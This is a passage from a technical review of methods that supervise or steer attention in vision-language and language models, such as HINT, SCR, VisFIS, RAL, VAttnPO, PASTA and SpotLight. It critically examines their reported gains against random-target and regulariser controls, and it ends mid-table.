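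A person and an AI evaluator both judged a sample of 200 masks. The person rated 154 accurate, 44 usable and 2 unusable. The AI evaluator was stricter, rating 123 accurate, 72 usable and 3 unusable, and it could not judge the other 2. If the sample is representative, between 3,300 and 8,300 of the 332,480 masks are of little use. One bad mask, for a kite, covered mostly sky, and another, for "women", covered a man.

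The evaluators saw the phrase but not the question or the answer, so the audit shows that the masks usually fit their phrases but not that the phrases identify the evidence for the answer. If the question asks what the man is flying and the reference answer is "the man is flying a kite", a mask on the man would pass the audit even though the evidence is the kite.

The mass loss tolerates masks that are too large, but not masks that leave out evidence. If SAM 3 finds a sofa but misses a blurred pet bed beside it, training moves attention away from the bed. A student that already overlooks blurred objects would then get worse at finding them. The missed pet bed described earlier fits this pattern, although Deng and colleagues do not trace it to a faulty mask.

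### A vision-language model as teacher for a small classifier

A teacher model that takes text prompts can also supply targets for a student that doesn't. In *Learning to Look*, Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits on the two versions of MNIST in which a shortcut reveals the label during training. Their teacher was WeCLIP+, which uses two existing image models, CLIP and DINO, to locate whatever a text prompt names.

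They gave WeCLIP+ the prompt "digit" and a list of background terms, and stored the map it produced for each image. The attention loss compared this map with the classifier's importance map, which they computed by class activation mapping, a method that shows which image regions contribute to a class score. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary network and three earlier methods that use human annotations.

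| Training | ColoredMNIST | DecoyMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty on marked regions (RRR) | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| Penalty on explanations that conflict with expert knowledge (CDEP) | 31.0% | 97.2% |
| Examples of human concepts (CDBS) | 50.9% | 98.9% |
| WeCLIP+ maps | 64.9% | 96.2% |

The automatic maps gave the best result on ColoredMNIST and came within three points of the best method on DecoyMNIST. The WeCLIP+ figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 0.4 points.

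People still supplied some of the knowledge. For DecoyMNIST, where a grey patch at the edge reveals the digit, the background terms included "corner", "patch" and "corner patch". These terms helped WeCLIP+ separate the shortcut from the digit, but someone had to know about the shortcut to write them. For ColoredMNIST, the researchers reduced each map to a thin band along the digit's outline because they knew the network should use shape instead of colour. Writing a few words and adding one processing step replaces marking thousands of images, but it doesn't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

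Digits on a plain background are also easy to locate, so these experiments hardly test what happens when the teacher is wrong. Photographs would be a harder test. Captioned pictures often show boats on water, so a teacher trained on them may include some of the water in its map for "boat". If so, the attention loss would reward a boat classifier for relying on the water, the shortcut it should unlearn. Yang and colleagues name the teacher's biases as a limitation and suggest using several teachers. This would help only if the teachers had different biases, and models trained on similar pictures may not.

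### A model that predicts human attention

Another way to get more targets is to train a model on the available human data and have it predict the rest. In *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017) used the mouse-deblurring maps of Das and colleagues to train a network to predict such a map from an image and a question. They then generated maps for a much larger question-answering dataset, VQA v2.0, and used them as attention targets for a second model that answered the questions. They reported more accurate attention and better answers.

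The predicted maps reproduce the habits of the people who made the original maps, such as stopping too early when counting players, and add the network's own mistakes. Centre bias makes the network's mistakes hard to see. A fixed map of the image centre already matches the human maps fairly well, so a network can get close to the level of human agreement by marking the middle of every image. Such a network would fail on questions about small objects near the edge, where a good target would be most useful.

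The network must also interpret the question correctly to predict where a person would look. If it can't recognise a sextant, it can't predict that people asked about the sextant will look at it, and a student trained on similar images probably can't recognise it either. More predicted maps don't solve this problem, because they contain no new information about where people look when asked about objects the network can't recognise.

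### Deleting the words that distract a student

All the targets so far mark a region or word that the student should attend to. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, instead looked for words that a small language model should ignore. Their method, LeaF, compares the small model with a larger one on mathematics and programming problems:

1. Collect problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong.
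2. For each model, compute how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each token. Rescale these gradients within each problem so that they range from 0 to 1.
3. Subtract the student's values from the teacher's and rescale the differences to the same range. Tokens below a threshold become candidates for deletion.
4. Delete one run of adjacent candidates at a time. The tokens count as distracting only if both models answer correctly without them.
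5. Train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities on both the original and the shortened problems.

Suppose a problem has four phrases, with values of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 for the teacher and 0.5, 0.4, 1.0 and 0 for the student. Subtracting the student's values from the teacher's gives 0.5, 0.2, −0.8 and 0, which become 1.00, 0.77, 0 and 0.62 after rescaling. Only the third phrase falls below a threshold of 0.10 and becomes a candidate, because the student is much more sensitive to it than the teacher.

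The rescaling always sets the lowest difference to 0, so every problem in which the differences vary has at least one candidate, even if the two models hardly disagree. The check in step 4 is therefore essential. It also means that a person has to supply only the correct answer, without deciding which words matter, because the models determine which deletions lead to that answer.

LeaF has no attention loss. It uses the importance maps to select which tokens to delete, then trains the student on the teacher's outputs. Guo and colleagues used two teachers, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 72 billion. The table gives average scores on three mathematics and three programming benchmarks. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's outputs without deleting anything. The last column shows the results when LeaF also deletes distracting tokens from the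 part of the solution already written.

| Student | Task | Before training | Ordinary distillation | LeaF, problem only | LeaF, problem and solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 24.96 | 33.03 | 34.40 | 34.71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Programming | 15.39 | 17.39 | 19.76 | 19.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 44.29 | 50.29 | 51.88 | 53.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Programming | 27.67 | 31.89 | 33.44 | 34.53 |
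| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Mathematics | 42.85 | 60.38 | 62.03 | 62.54 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Programming | 14.43 | 19.78 | 20.97 | 21.92 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary distillation, and LeaF added another 1.2 to 2.9 points. The paper's headline gain of 2.41 points in mathematics uses the better of the two LeaF versions on each benchmark. The version in the last column gained 2.25 points on average.

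Guo and colleagues also tested a version that deleted the same number of tokens at random. It did worse than ordinary distillation on two of the three mathematics benchmarks and slightly better on the third, so the choice of tokens mattered. Deleting all candidate tokens at once was worse than deleting one run of consecutive tokens at a time, probably because it left broken sentences.

Their initial experiment is weaker evidence. They removed distracting tokens from training problems without retraining the student, and accuracy rose by more than 20% in mathematics and 10% in programming. But they had selected only problems the student got wrong, so any change to the wording could only raise the score. They report no comparison with random deletions for this experiment.

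Checking the answers filters out many bad targets, though a student could still reach the right answer by luck after a deletion. The check does not correct weaknesses that the teacher and student share. If an irrelevant number distracts both models equally, the difference between their gradients is close to zero and the number stays in the problem. If the number makes the teacher fail, the problem never enters the set. Guo and colleagues list the dependence on a strong teacher as a limitation.

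### Reinforcing the attention behind successful answers

A model can also learn from its own better attempts. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu et al., 2026) builds on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question (eight in this paper), and a program rewards those that are correct and in the right format. Each answer gets an advantage, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of those with a negative advantage less likely.

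Reinforced Attention Learning (RAL) applies the same advantage to attention, with the correct answer as the only human input. For each token of an answer, it records the last layer's attention weights over all earlier tokens, averaged over heads. As training changes the model, RAL measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the new weights and the recorded ones and multiplies it by the answer's advantage. Minimising this product keeps attention close to the recorded pattern after a good answer and pushes it away after a bad one.

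The recorded pattern is a weaker guide than a target map because the attention term contains no information about where the evidence is. When an update begins, the new attention weights equal the recorded ones, so the gradient of the divergence is zero. The attention term has no effect until the rest of the training has moved the weights. It then opposes that movement if the answer was good and amplifies it if the answer was bad, whatever its direction.

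Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images and videos. They also tested a version in which a teacher, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, supplied attention targets for the answers the smaller model had written. The table averages seven image and seven video benchmarks, leaving out MME because it uses a different scale.

| Training | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.0 | 59.0 |
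| GRPO | 61.7 | 59.5 |
| RAL | 64.7 | 60.8 |
| Distillation of the teacher's outputs | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Distillation of the teacher's outputs and attention | 63.6 | 61.1 |

RAL beat GRPO by 3.0 points on images, but nearly half of that gap came from GRPO making the model worse. RAL gained 1.7 points on images and 1.8 on videos over the original model. Its lead over GRPO on V* grew from 1.6 to 6.3 points as the limit on image tokens rose from 512 to 2,048. This fits the idea that attention matters more when there is more to search through. However, V* has only 191 questions, so a 6.3-point lead is about 12 answers.

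Adding the larger model's attention to ordinary distillation raised scores by 1.7 points on images and 1.5 on videos. These figures need some caution because four of the eight image scores are identical to those of another version of RAL, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

RAL makes errors when the reward is a poor measure of whether the model attended to the right evidence. Suppose a model cannot read a chart and answers a question about it eight times by guessing among four options. On average, two answers are right, and RAL favours the attention behind these two over the attention behind the other six, although none of the eight used the evidence. Over many questions, such random effects should partly cancel out. But if a shortcut makes the guesses right more often than chance, the effects do not cancel out, and training strengthens the shortcut.

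RAL makes the opposite error when a model finds the evidence but reasons incorrectly, because it then pushes the model away from good attention. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated how common the two kinds of failure are in four vision-language models on 17 benchmarks. They gave each model better descriptions of the images it had failed on and, separately, gave the model's own descriptions to a stronger model to reason from. Which remedy repaired more errors depended on both the model and the benchmark, so a wrong answer is not reliable evidence of misplaced attention. On MME, for example, better reasoning repaired more errors for two Qwen models, while better descriptions repaired far more for Gemma 3 27B.

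The training method GRAD uses the attention of the best answer in a group as a target for the weaker answers, and does not push attention away from anything. The paper reports improvements for two model sizes on seven benchmarks. A lucky guess can still become the target, but if the model attends to the right places and then makes an arithmetic mistake, the mistake no longer counts against the attention pattern.

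Both methods need rewards to vary within the group. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds 34% of the time. If the chance is 1%, this falls to 8%. When all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and RAL has no effect. So a model that never finds the evidence for a certain kind of question never produces the attention pattern it would need to learn from.

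### Attention under the known correct answer

*VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) obtains a reference even when none of the sampled answers is right, by giving the model the correct answer along with the image and question and recording where it attends while processing that answer. The assumption is that a model told "the scarf is red" will attend to the scarf.

The method averages the attention weights of one layer over all heads and all tokens of the correct answer, and rescales them to sum to one over the image patches. It makes a similar attention map for each token of each sampled answer, and scores its similarity to the correct answer's map from 0 to 1. The method raises a token's advantage if its similarity is above the average for its answer, and lowers it if the similarity is below. These corrections grow larger towards the end of the answer, and a final adjustment makes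 them sum to zero, so the answer's average advantage stays the same.

Suppose an answer has four tokens with similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, and an advantage of 1. The average similarity is 0.7, so with a full-strength correction that ignores position, the advantages become 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0. If the answer is wrong and its advantage is −1, they become −0.8, −1.0, −1.2 and −1.0, so the token whose attention was closest to the reference is penalised least. If all eight answers are wrong and the advantage is 0, the corrections are still 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 0.

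VAttnPO changes how much each token counts in training, but has no loss that pulls attention toward the reference. The model may attend differently afterwards, but only because training changed which tokens it tends to write.

Before training, Zheng and colleagues checked whether the reference contained useful information. They sampled eight answers to each of 200 questions and found that attention was closer to the reference in right answers than in wrong ones. The difference almost disappeared when they shuffled the reference's patches, so it depended on where attention fell, not just on how concentrated it was. They also found that blocking access to the answer tokens that had attended most to the reference region reduced the probability of the original answer more than blocking access to other answer tokens did.

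The main experiment used Qwen3-VL-8B and 168,460 multiple-choice questions about images and videos.

| Benchmark | Original model | GRPO | VAttnPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 81.15 | 83.25 | 87.43 |
| HRBench 4K | 77.38 | 77.50 | 80.62 |
| MMVP | 80.00 | 81.00 | 82.33 |
| MMMU-Pro | 52.95 | 54.28 | 55.95 |
| MuirBench | 60.35 | 61.54 | 65.62 |
| BLINK | 67.18 | 68.23 | 69.07 |
| Average | 69.84 | 70.97 | 73.50 |

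VAttnPO raised the average score by 3.7 points, compared with 1.1 for GRPO. It also did better than the strongest method that learns from output probabilities, which averaged 71.27. Some of the differences amount to only a few answers, such as eight on V* and four on MMVP, but scores improved on all six benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues also report gains over GRPO for two other models.

A correct answer can still produce a wrong reference. In multiple-choice data, the answer may be a single letter, and attention at that letter may not fall on the evidence. A model can also process a correct answer without detecting what makes it correct. If it fails to detect the fourth stripe on an altered Adidas logo, supplying the answer "four" may only make it attend to the logo as a whole, and the reference then favours tokens that also attend to the whole logo.

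Because the student supplies its own reference, any detail that the image encoder misses is missing from both. The correct answer can direct attention to something the model would otherwise have overlooked, but it cannot recover details that the encoder has already lost.

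## Checking that a gain comes from better attention

Attention supervision adds a loss that also changes how closely a model fits its training data. On some tests, this change alone raises accuracy, regardless of where the attention targets point. The history of HINT and SCR, two methods from 2019, shows how large this effect can be.

### HINT and SCR

Researchers designed both methods to make question-answering models rely on the image instead of guessing from the question. In one widely used dataset, the answer to about 40% of questions beginning with "what sport" is "tennis", so a model can do well on them without the image. VQA-CP rearranges the data so that the most common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets.

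In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) started from UpDown and used the mouse-deblurring maps of Das and colleagues, which covered about 6% of the questions. They gave each image region two scores. The human score compares the map's average value inside the region with its average value outside. The network score is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. For every pair of regions that the two scores rank differently, the HINT loss adds the difference between the network scores.

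Suppose three regions have human scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and network scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The network scores the first region 0.3 below the second and 0.2 below the third, so the loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The second and third regions are in the right order and add nothing to the loss.

HINT raised UpDown's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same ranking loss to attention weights instead of gradients left it at 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain this with a deletion test, in which the effect of hiding a region had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. A model could therefore learn human-like attention weights that have little influence on its answers.

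*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) addressed a different error. When asked what a man was eating, a model relied on the region with a banana but answered "hot dog", which was a much more common answer in training. Their method, SCR, starts with six regions that probably matter and finds the one with the most influence on the correct answer. One loss term penalises regions outside the set that influence the correct answer more. Another reduces the chosen region's influence on wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one.

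SCR reached 49.5% on VQA-CP with regions taken from people's written explanations, 49.1% with the mouse-deblurring maps, and 48.5% with regions that software found by looking for objects named in the question or answer. Because such different sources gave similar results, it was unclear how much the choice of regions mattered.

### The same gains with random targets

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, answered this by training both methods on meaningless targets. For inverted targets, they replaced each human score with one minus that score, so the least relevant regions scored highest. For random targets, they drew each score at random between 0 and 1. They also tried a loss with no targets, which pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, toward zero.

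They tested the models on VQA-CPv2 and on VQA v2, the original dataset, where training and test questions have similar answers. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQA v2, training | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown alone | 84.0% | 40.1% | 83.4% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human targets | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.7% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted targets | 71.2% | 48.0% | 73.5% | 60.3% |
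| HINT, random targets | 72.0% | 48.1% | 73.0% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human targets | 75.9% | 49.1% | 77.9% | 61.3% |
| SCR, inverted targets | 75.7% | 49.2% | 74.1% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random targets | 70.0% | 49.1% | 78.0% | 61.4% |
| Zero-score loss, no targets | 78.0% | 48.9% | 80.1% | 62.6% |

On the VQA-CPv2 test, the content of the targets made almost no difference. Drawing new random scores in every epoch gave almost the same results as keeping them fixed. Shrestha and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions of either method, with p-values of 0.3 or higher. The zero-score loss performed as well even though they applied it to only 1% of the training examples.

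### Why a weaker fit raised accuracy

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked as regularisers, which keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CPv2, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data. A model that learns to favour "no" therefore does badly on the test, and anything that weakens this bias raises its score.

Suppose the answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions is "no" in training, but only 20% in the test. A model that always answers "no" gets 80% right in training and 20% in the test. If a regulariser makes it guess "yes" and "no" equally often, at random, it gets about 50% right in both. Test accuracy rises by about 30 points, although the model never uses the image.

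The results by question type fit this account. HINT with human targets raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%. On number questions, which often require finding and counting objects, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%, and on all other questions from 47.2% to 47.5%. With random targets, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose slightly more, to 66.9%.

The account also explains the drop on VQA v2, where the habits learned in training remain useful. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain on this dataset, from 62.85% to 63.38%, but they continued the ordinary training on all questions, including those without human maps. Shrestha and colleagues also saw small gains when they did this, but accuracy fell steadily when they trained only on the questions with maps, as they had for VQA-CPv2.

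### What the human targets did change

The human targets had some effect on which regions the models' answers depended on. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often a correct answer depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones. With human targets, this happened in 70.24% of correct answers for HINT and 80.22% for SCR, both lower than with the other targets. UpDown usually receives 36 regions per image, so a region chosen at random would fall outside the top three about 92% of the time. HINT's models did clearly better than chance, but most of their correct answers still depended most on a region outside the top three.

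Some results also differed despite the equal overall scores. On questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers, SCR scored 48.0% with human targets and 45.1% with random ones, but this was offset by a higher score with random targets on yes-or-no questions. On VQA v2, HINT scored 1.8 points higher with human targets than with random ones. The content of the targets may therefore have prevented some loss of accuracy, but no version did better than UpDown alone on that dataset.

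### Supervision that fails with random targets

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, showed that marked regions can improve answers beyond what a regulariser achieves. Their method, VisFIS, adds four terms to the task loss:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should answer correctly when it sees only the marked regions.
- **Uncertainty:** it should spread its probability evenly over all answers when it sees only unmarked regions.
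- **Invariance:** the importance scores of unmarked regions should be close to zero.
- **Alignment:** the importance map should resemble the human one.

The method was compared with HINT, SCR and a version of UpDown that had to answer with random regions hidden. This version needs no marked regions. In "shifted" tests, the common answers differ from those in the training data.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI, unshifted | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, unshifted | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, unshifted | VQA-HAT, shifted |
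|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown alone | 71.37% | 36.80% | 51.82% | 31.80% | 37.53% | 28.76% |
| Random hiding | 71.72% | 39.08% | 51.59% | 31.65% | 37.99% | 29.34% |
| HINT | 71.32% | 37.96% | 51.38% | 31.99% | 36.93% | 27.38% |
| SCR | 71.48% | 37.31% | 51.54% | 31.61% | 37.24% | 28.26% |
| VisFIS | 72.82% | 43.78% | 54.81% | 34.88% | 38.75% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS, random targets | 69.70% | 33.28% | 49.82% | 29.93% | 37.16% | 27.51% |

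VisFIS improved accuracy on both kinds of test, which a method that only weakens answer habits would not do. HINT and SCR never did significantly better than the best version without marked regions.

The fall with random targets shows that wrong targets do harm, but it doesn't measure how much correct ones help. The sufficiency term trains the model to answer correctly with everything outside the marked regions hidden. If the marks are random, this often hides the evidence, so the model has to learn to answer without it. Random hiding is a fairer comparison because it hides different regions each time. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, it gained 2.3 points without any marks, compared with 7.0 for VisFIS, which leaves 4.7 points attributable to the marks.

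Ying and colleagues also gave random targets to one term at a time. On the same test, accuracy fell to 36.70% with random targets for sufficiency, 39.58% for alignment and 41.87% for uncertainty. With random targets for invariance, it was 44.20%, slightly higher than with the correct ones. A control on the whole method would not have shown that the invariance term did not need the human data.

Used alone, alignment raised accuracy on shifted data by 4.8 points, sufficiency by 4.1, invariance by 2.1 and uncertainty by 1.5. Combining them gave the highest accuracy, but the resulting importance maps had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the human maps, compared with 0.29 for UpDown alone. Closer agreement with human maps was associated with more correct answers only when the model's map was also faithful.

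The size of the gain depends on the test and the model. Ying and colleagues also divided the questions in CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, into training and test sets in three other ways. The gain on the shifted test sets was then 2.4 to 3.4 points instead of 7.0. For LXMERT, a transformer already trained on images and text, the gain was only 1.1 points.

### When the image features lack the evidence

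Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such tests underestimate these methods. UpDown and LXMERT receive features from an object detector rather than the image itself. If the detector misses a cow or misidentifies it, attending to the right place cannot give the model the answer. In their experiments with GQA, the features contained everything relevant for only 30% of training questions and about 26% of test questions.

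The targets were unreliable too. Researchers usually match marked areas to detected regions by location. This selected an average of 5.4 regions per question, of which only 2.6 also had the right content.

To check the content, Reich and Schultz replaced the usual features with word vectors for each object's name and attributes, plus its coordinates. They then corrected or added missing objects in the training data. They left the test features unchanged, but also reported separate results for questions whose features were complete. The table gives the gain in points on shifted questions with complete features, relative to the same model trained on the same features without attention supervision.

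| Method | UpDown, detected features | UpDown, corrected features | LXMERT, detected features | LXMERT, corrected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | 1.7 | 6.3 | −3.3 | 2.8 |
| Loss on attention weights | −0.7 | 3.6 | – | – |
| HINT | −1.1 | 1.6 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| SCR | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

For UpDown, every method worked better with corrected features, including the loss on attention weights that had failed for Selvaraju and colleagues. The corrected features alone raised UpDown's accuracy by 6.6 points, slightly more than the largest gain from supervision. For LXMERT, only VisFIS clearly benefited.

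Faulty features could partly explain why Shrestha and colleagues saw so little difference between human and random targets, because a target on the wrong object is not much better than a random one. But the original explanation of the 2019 gains still fails, because the gains also appeared with inverted targets and with no targets. Reich and Schultz report no runs with random targets, so some of the gains in the table could come from regularisation. They also found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, which uses the same mouse-deblurring maps as HINT. They attribute this partly to sparse object labels and to questions that refer less directly to visible objects.

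In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined whether shifted tests require the evidence at all. On a shifted GQA test, UpDown answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but two thirds of these correct answers did not rely on the relevant objects. Most correct answers on VQA-CPv2 did not rely on them either.

They therefore built a stricter test. For a question whose answer is "cat", they replaced the features of the relevant region with those of a dog or a bird and kept the question the same. UpDown answered correctly in 16.3% of these altered cases, and in 64.4% after training with corrected features. It rarely answered correctly without the relevant object. Altered photographs, such as the animals with an extra leg described earlier, could be used to test models that take raw images in the same way.

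### A procedure for checking a gain

These results suggest a set of comparisons for any method of attention supervision:

1. Train a baseline on the same examples for the same number of steps, with any added modules but without the attention loss.
2. Train versions with the real targets, inverted targets and random targets.
3. Train a version with a regulariser that needs no targets, such as the zero-score loss or random hiding.
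4. Choose the weight of each loss on separate validation data, and try equally many values for every version.
5. Report accuracy on the training data, an unshifted test and a shifted test, broken down by question type.
6. Repeat every run with several random seeds.
7. Run the deletion test on the evidence region and on other regions of the same size.

The gain from the targets' content is a method's margin over the best version without correct targets. On VQA-CPv2, HINT scores 8.1 points above the untrained-target baseline but 0.7 points below the zero-score loss.

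Random attention targets can come from other examples, which preserves their usual size and position. These targets still mark the centre of the image more often than the edges, so this control measures only the effect of what is specific to each question. Drawing the scores at random removes the centre bias as well. Using both controls shows whether a gain comes from a general preference for the centre.

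A control that harms the model can exaggerate the value of the real targets. In the study by Sarch and colleagues, the model trained with gaze as a hint did much better than one trained on fixations from other trials, but only slightly better than one trained without gaze. The baseline in step 1 is therefore as important as the random targets.

At least two of the 2025 and 2026 methods described in the previous two sections have a control of this kind. Sarch and colleagues use exchanged fixations, and Guo and colleagues use random deletions. These methods are not a systematic sample, so the count does not show how common such controls are.

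Step 4 matters because the right amount of regularisation depends on the test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) calls flawed the common practice of stopping training at the epoch with the highest accuracy on the VQA-CP test itself. In the paper's results for a regulariser that uses random images, raising the weight from 1 to 8 left accuracy on the shifted test almost unchanged, at 46.6% and 47.0%, but lowered accuracy on unshifted questions from 58.2% to 54.9%, a loss that the shifted test alone would not show.

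Variation between seeds matters most when the margin is small. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the average of five runs is 1.0 point higher with real targets than with random ones. The 95% interval for the difference is then about −0.2 to 2.2 points. Because that interval includes zero, five runs of each version would not be enough to show that real targets work better.

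The deletion test in step 7 cannot replace a shifted test. Ying and colleagues measured how accurate their models were when they saw only the marked regions. Across the UpDown models trained on CLEVR-XAI, this score correlated with accuracy on shifted questions at 0.33, while ordinary accuracy on unshifted questions correlated with it at 0.86.

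## Redirecting a language model's attention at inference time

Unlike attention supervision, attention steering needs no target maps, but someone has to mark the part of the prompt that deserves more weight.

### Multiplying the weights on a highlighted span

The basic operation multiplies the attention weight of every token in the highlighted span by a factor m. It then divides all the weights by their new total, so that they sum to one again. Adding ln m to the scores of those tokens before the softmax has exactly the same effect, because e^(score + ln m) equals m × e^score. If the span held a share p of the weight, it now holds:

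new share = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.10 and m = 5, the new share is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.90), or 0.36. To reach a share s, m must be s(1 − p) / (p(1 − s)). Raising the span's share from 0.10 to 0.30 takes a factor of 0.27 / 0.07, or 3.86.

Every token outside the span loses the same proportion of its weight. In the first case, the combined share of these tokens falls from 0.90 to 0.64, so each keeps 71% of its former weight, whether or not the token matters to the output. Tokens within the span keep the same weights relative to one another, as do tokens outside it.

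The same factor affects heads very differently:

| Share of the span before steering | After, m = 5 | After, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Scaling up a span's attention weight relative to other tokens by a factor of 5 has little effect in a head that gave the span almost no weight, but a factor of 100 raises the span's share from 1% to about half. A steering method therefore has to specify both the factor and the heads it applies to.

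### Steering selected heads

PASTA (Zhang et al., 2023) multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01 and rescales, which amounts to m = 100. This is too strong to apply to every head at once. When Zhang and colleagues steered all heads of LLaMA-7B, the model did worse on a formatting task than without steering. They suggest that the marked span then crowds out other information the model needs. Attention sinks may add to the problem. Many heads put their surplus weight on a sink, which is among the unmarked tokens, so steering moves that weight onto the span.

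They find suitable heads by trial:

1. Take about 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks.
2. Steer one head at a time and measure how well the model does on each task.
3. Rank the heads separately for each task, and keep those that rank among the top k on all four.

For the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B, this takes about four million steered runs, but they only need to be done once per model. With k = 400, 53 heads remained. If the four rankings were unrelated, only about 24 heads would be in the top 400 of all four, so a head that helps with one task tends to help with others.

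Two of the tasks highlight an instruction after a short biography, either to give the person's occupation in JSON (a structured text format) or to replace "he" and "she" with "they". A third highlights the biography's first sentence and asks for the occupation. The fourth states an old and a new fact, for instance that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball and now plays baseball, and highlights the new one. These are the results for LLaMA-7B, in percent:

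| Prompt or method | Valid JSON | Right occupation in JSON | Pronouns changed | Occupation | New fact preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.0 | 54.9 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 58.5 |
| Asterisks around the span | 18.6 | 12.7 | 39.1 | 90.6 | 57.7 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 84.9 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the other three tasks | 88.2 | 49.1 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 98.8 |
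| PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks | 96.6 | 85.1 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 22 points over worked examples comes from the last row. Someone with a new task and no labelled data for it can expect a gain closer to the 12-point average in the row above.

In that row, the model also produced valid JSON more often than with the plain prompt, but as a side effect it put the right occupation in it less often. Both changes were larger for GPT-J, the other model. With heads chosen on all four tasks, its share of valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, while the share with the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. The highlight covered the instruction but not the biography, which contains the occupation. Steering more heads made the models follow the instruction even more closely, but beyond some point the content and fluency of the output got worse. Zhang and colleagues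 recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

### Steering every head more gently

Searching for which attention heads to steer takes millions of trial runs, which is a lot of computation for emphasising one sentence. Two methods from 2025 skip the search and steer all heads with smaller factors.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, set a target share t for the highlighted span (0.10 in their experiments). In any head where the span's share p is below the target, their method, SpotLight, multiplies the span's weights by t/p. It leaves other heads unchanged. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then gives the span a share of t / (t + 1 − p), which is below the target. If p is 0.02 and t is 0.10, the factor is 5 and the new share is 0.093. The shortfall grows with the target. If p is 0.10 and t is 0.30, the factor is 3 and the new share is 0.25. Reaching 0.30 would require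 the factor of 3.86 calculated above.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. On average, the models followed all the instructions in 43% of prompts without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. They report that SpotLight's average relative gain over the unsteered models is 26%, but it is 18% when calculated from the scores in their table, and 26% is the gain for the smallest model alone.

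The benefit was larger in long conversations. Over five turns, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with it. The benefit also depended on the kind of instruction. Steering helped most with structure, such as output formats and templates, and did nothing for requests to be helpful or supportive. Venkateswaran and Contractor suggest that meeting such requests depends on the model's abilities, which extra attention doesn't improve.

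They also tried a reading task, HotpotQA, where two of ten paragraphs contain the facts needed for the answer. Highlighting those facts raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 50% to 55%, compared with 52% for PASTA. The gain is small given that the model no longer had to find the facts itself.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* presents InstABoost, a simpler method that adds the same constant to the span's scores in all heads and layers. It differs most from SpotLight in heads that give the span little attention. If the span's share of a head's attention is 0.001, SpotLight with a target of 0.10 multiplies the span's weights by 100, while InstABoost with m = 5 raises the share only to 0.005. SpotLight therefore makes heads attend to the span even though they may do something unrelated, while InstABoost mostly affects heads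 that already attend to it.

The paper compares the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Success is the share of answers that follow the instruction or, for questions, are correct.

| Method | Adopting a persona | Expressing an emotion | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction without steering | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 |
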